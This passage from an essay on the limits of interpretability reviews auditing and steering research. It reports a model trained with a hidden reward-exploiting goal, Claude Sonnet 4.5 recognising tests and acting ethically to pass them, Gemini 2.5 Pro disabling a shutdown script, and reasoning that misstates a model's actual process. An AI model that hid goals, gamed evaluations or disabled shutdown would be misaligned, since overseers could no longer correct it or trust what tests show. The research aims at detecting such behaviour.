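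Kästner and Crook also describe how knowing the way a model is organised can help people foresee its mistakes. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and its written name, which made the error easy to explain and to predict in other cases.

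In reply to worries about complexity, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers don't need to explain every parameter, because the same patterns recur many times within a network. They concede that neuroscientists still lack a comprehensive explanation of the brain after decades of work. But AI researchers have an advantage over neuroscientists, because they can record every neuron in a network and repeat any experiment they like. Even perfect access doesn't solve the problem of combinations, though, because a researcher still has to decide which of several hundred trillion pairs to examine.

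Rabiza supports the same strategy but is more cautious about how far it can go. Some complex systems may be non-decomposable, meaning that each part's behaviour depends so heavily on the others that studying it separately reveals little. Researchers might then explain small subsystems well but be unable to combine the explanations. Rabiza also draws on Creel's distinction between kinds of transparency. Someone can know a system's components and their connections without knowing the high-level rules that govern the whole, or what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. He suggests that scientists could study the overall pattern of connections instead where decomposition fails.

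Like Nanda, Rabiza presents the difficulty as mainly practical. Complete knowledge of the components, activities and organisation of a deep network may be out of reach with current methods and resources, but he does not argue that it is impossible in principle. The opacity is therefore relative on San Pedro's reading of Humphreys, however long it lasts.

Amodei is much more hopeful. He would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability will provide what he calls an MRI for AI, a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to detect *most* model problems reliably by 2027. The MRI comparison suits this modest aim, because a doctor can find a tumour on a scan without understanding how the brain works. As Hendrycks and Hiscott point out, an MRI scan can show which areas of the brain are involved in a task, but nobody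 can use it to follow a thought from neuron to neuron. Amodei could therefore win his bet even if premise 5 is false.

### Finding a planted goal

A blind auditing game gave some support to this medical model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the automatic scoring system used in its training by exploiting that system's errors. They then asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

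The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data, and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. Amodei reports that some of them used interpretability tools productively. Those tools may not have been necessary, because the same teams could also search the data in which the researchers had planted the goal. Still, the teams discovered an important fact about the model's behaviour without knowing how it produced any of its answers.

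This makes the model less opaque, since its hidden goal is surely relevant to predicting what it will do. But the teams knew there was something to find, which an auditor of an ordinary model does not know. If she finds nothing, she faces the problem Nanda described.

### The pragmatic turn at DeepMind

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders. At the end of the year, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering in favour of "pragmatic" interpretability. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measures progress on concrete test tasks, and tries the simplest method first.

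One reason was that near-complete explanations seemed far out of reach. Another was the team's own experience. It had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but it did not know how small the error had to be for the results to be useful. Practical tests were more informative. The researchers had expected classifiers built from the autoencoders' features to work better than others on unfamiliar kinds of text, but they mostly did not. Autoencoders were more helpful when researchers did not yet know what to look for.

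The team's favourite example comes from Anthropic's usual pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions, had fallen to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that this simple form of steering was more effective than complex methods.

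The researchers only needed to find one relevant variable and change it, without knowing how Sonnet recognises a test or how that recognition changes its answers. But the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so 8% is not an upper limit, and the experiment cannot show what other variables might distort the results.

This success supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's preference for working with broad patterns, but it also counts against their claim that looking inside models has been almost worthless. It gives little support to premise 5. DeepMind's team stopped pursuing a complete explanation because other work seemed more valuable, and they say they cannot rule out that more ambitious projects would succeed with enough time and investment.

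*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse transformers, replies that the ambitious programme is far from dead, citing progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. Another critic, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, worries that a field which rewards performance on tasks will stop producing understanding, because only work that beats simpler methods will survive. If that happened, a long period without complete explanations would be weak evidence that they are impossible, since few people would have been looking for them.

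### Descriptions of a state in words

Some newer methods describe what a model's activations contain without recovering the mechanism that produced them. In a natural language autoencoder, a 2026 method, a component called the verbalizer turns the activations into a written description. An auditor can then read a sentence instead of inspecting hundreds of features from a sparse autoencoder.

The obvious way to check a description is to reconstruct the activations from it. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must carry much of the information in the activations, but it may also contain false statements that don't affect the reconstruction. For example, if a description reads "a question about tax law from an anxious user" and the reconstruction is just as good without the last four words, the verbalizer might have invented the user's anxiety. *The Pragmatic Interpretability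 Trap* similarly objects that the verbalizer can hallucinate the thinking people want to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

An auditor could test a description by changing the activations. If she alters the part that supposedly represents tax law, the model should start to answer a different question. That result would show that the model uses this information, just as Li and colleagues' edits showed that their model used its representation of the Othello board.

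In Humphreys's terms, an accurate and well-tested description makes a network less opaque because someone learns a relevant fact about it. She still doesn't know how the network arrived at that state or what it will do next. The verbalizer is itself an opaque network. Probes have the same limitation on a smaller scale, but each one tests for a single thing, and researchers can often check the result. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring, but he doubts that they could detect deception with more than 99% confidence in new models and unfamiliar situations.

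### Beyond a single forward pass

Almost every explanation of a language model so far concerns one forward pass, the run through the layers that produces one token. A deployed system may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. It may also search the web, run programs and save notes for later. The elements relevant to explaining its behavior then include text and events outside the network.

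Written reasoning can make a system easier to understand. DeepMind's team studied cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, disabled a script that would have shut it down. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They explained the behaviour and confirmed their explanation without examining the model's activations.

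This works only if the written reasoning reflects the real process. Haiku's description of how it added 36 and 59 did not match how it actually did so. Nanda thinks a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down important intermediate steps, which would make its written reasoning more informative on hard tasks than on easy ones. Other researchers expect future models to reason in internal codes that people cannot read, which would remove that advantage.

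A different problem is that an agent's behavior also depends on its tools and surroundings. Some critics argue that the quickest way to predict what a complex agent will do in a complex environment is to run it there, so studying its internals will not allow reliable predictions. That may be true, but it applies to well-understood systems too. We can understand how a delivery driver chooses a route and still be unable to predict the route without knowing the traffic. Kästner and Crook accept that mechanistic knowledge will not predict every effect of a model in society. The optimist can accept this too, provided that premise 5 is only about knowing how the system would respond to each situation, not which situations will arise.

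An explanation could also go out of date if the system keeps learning after its release. Nanda is not very worried about this, because he expects small updates to leave most interpretations intact, and researchers could repeat their analysis after large ones. This would take much more work if a model learned continuously from everything it did.

When many agents interact, even perfect knowledge of each one may not reveal what they will do together. Suppose two online shops sell the same book and set their prices automatically. One program always charges 1.27 times the other shop's price, and the other always charges 0.998 times the first shop's. Each rule is simple and seems harmless, but together they raise the price by about 27% in every round, and a $20 book costs more than a million dollars after 46 rounds. Anyone can predict this by multiplying the two numbers, so understanding the parts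 is enough to understand this system, but only if someone thinks to combine them. A thousand language models that send one another messages have no such simple rules to combine, and researchers would probably have to run them together to find out what they do.
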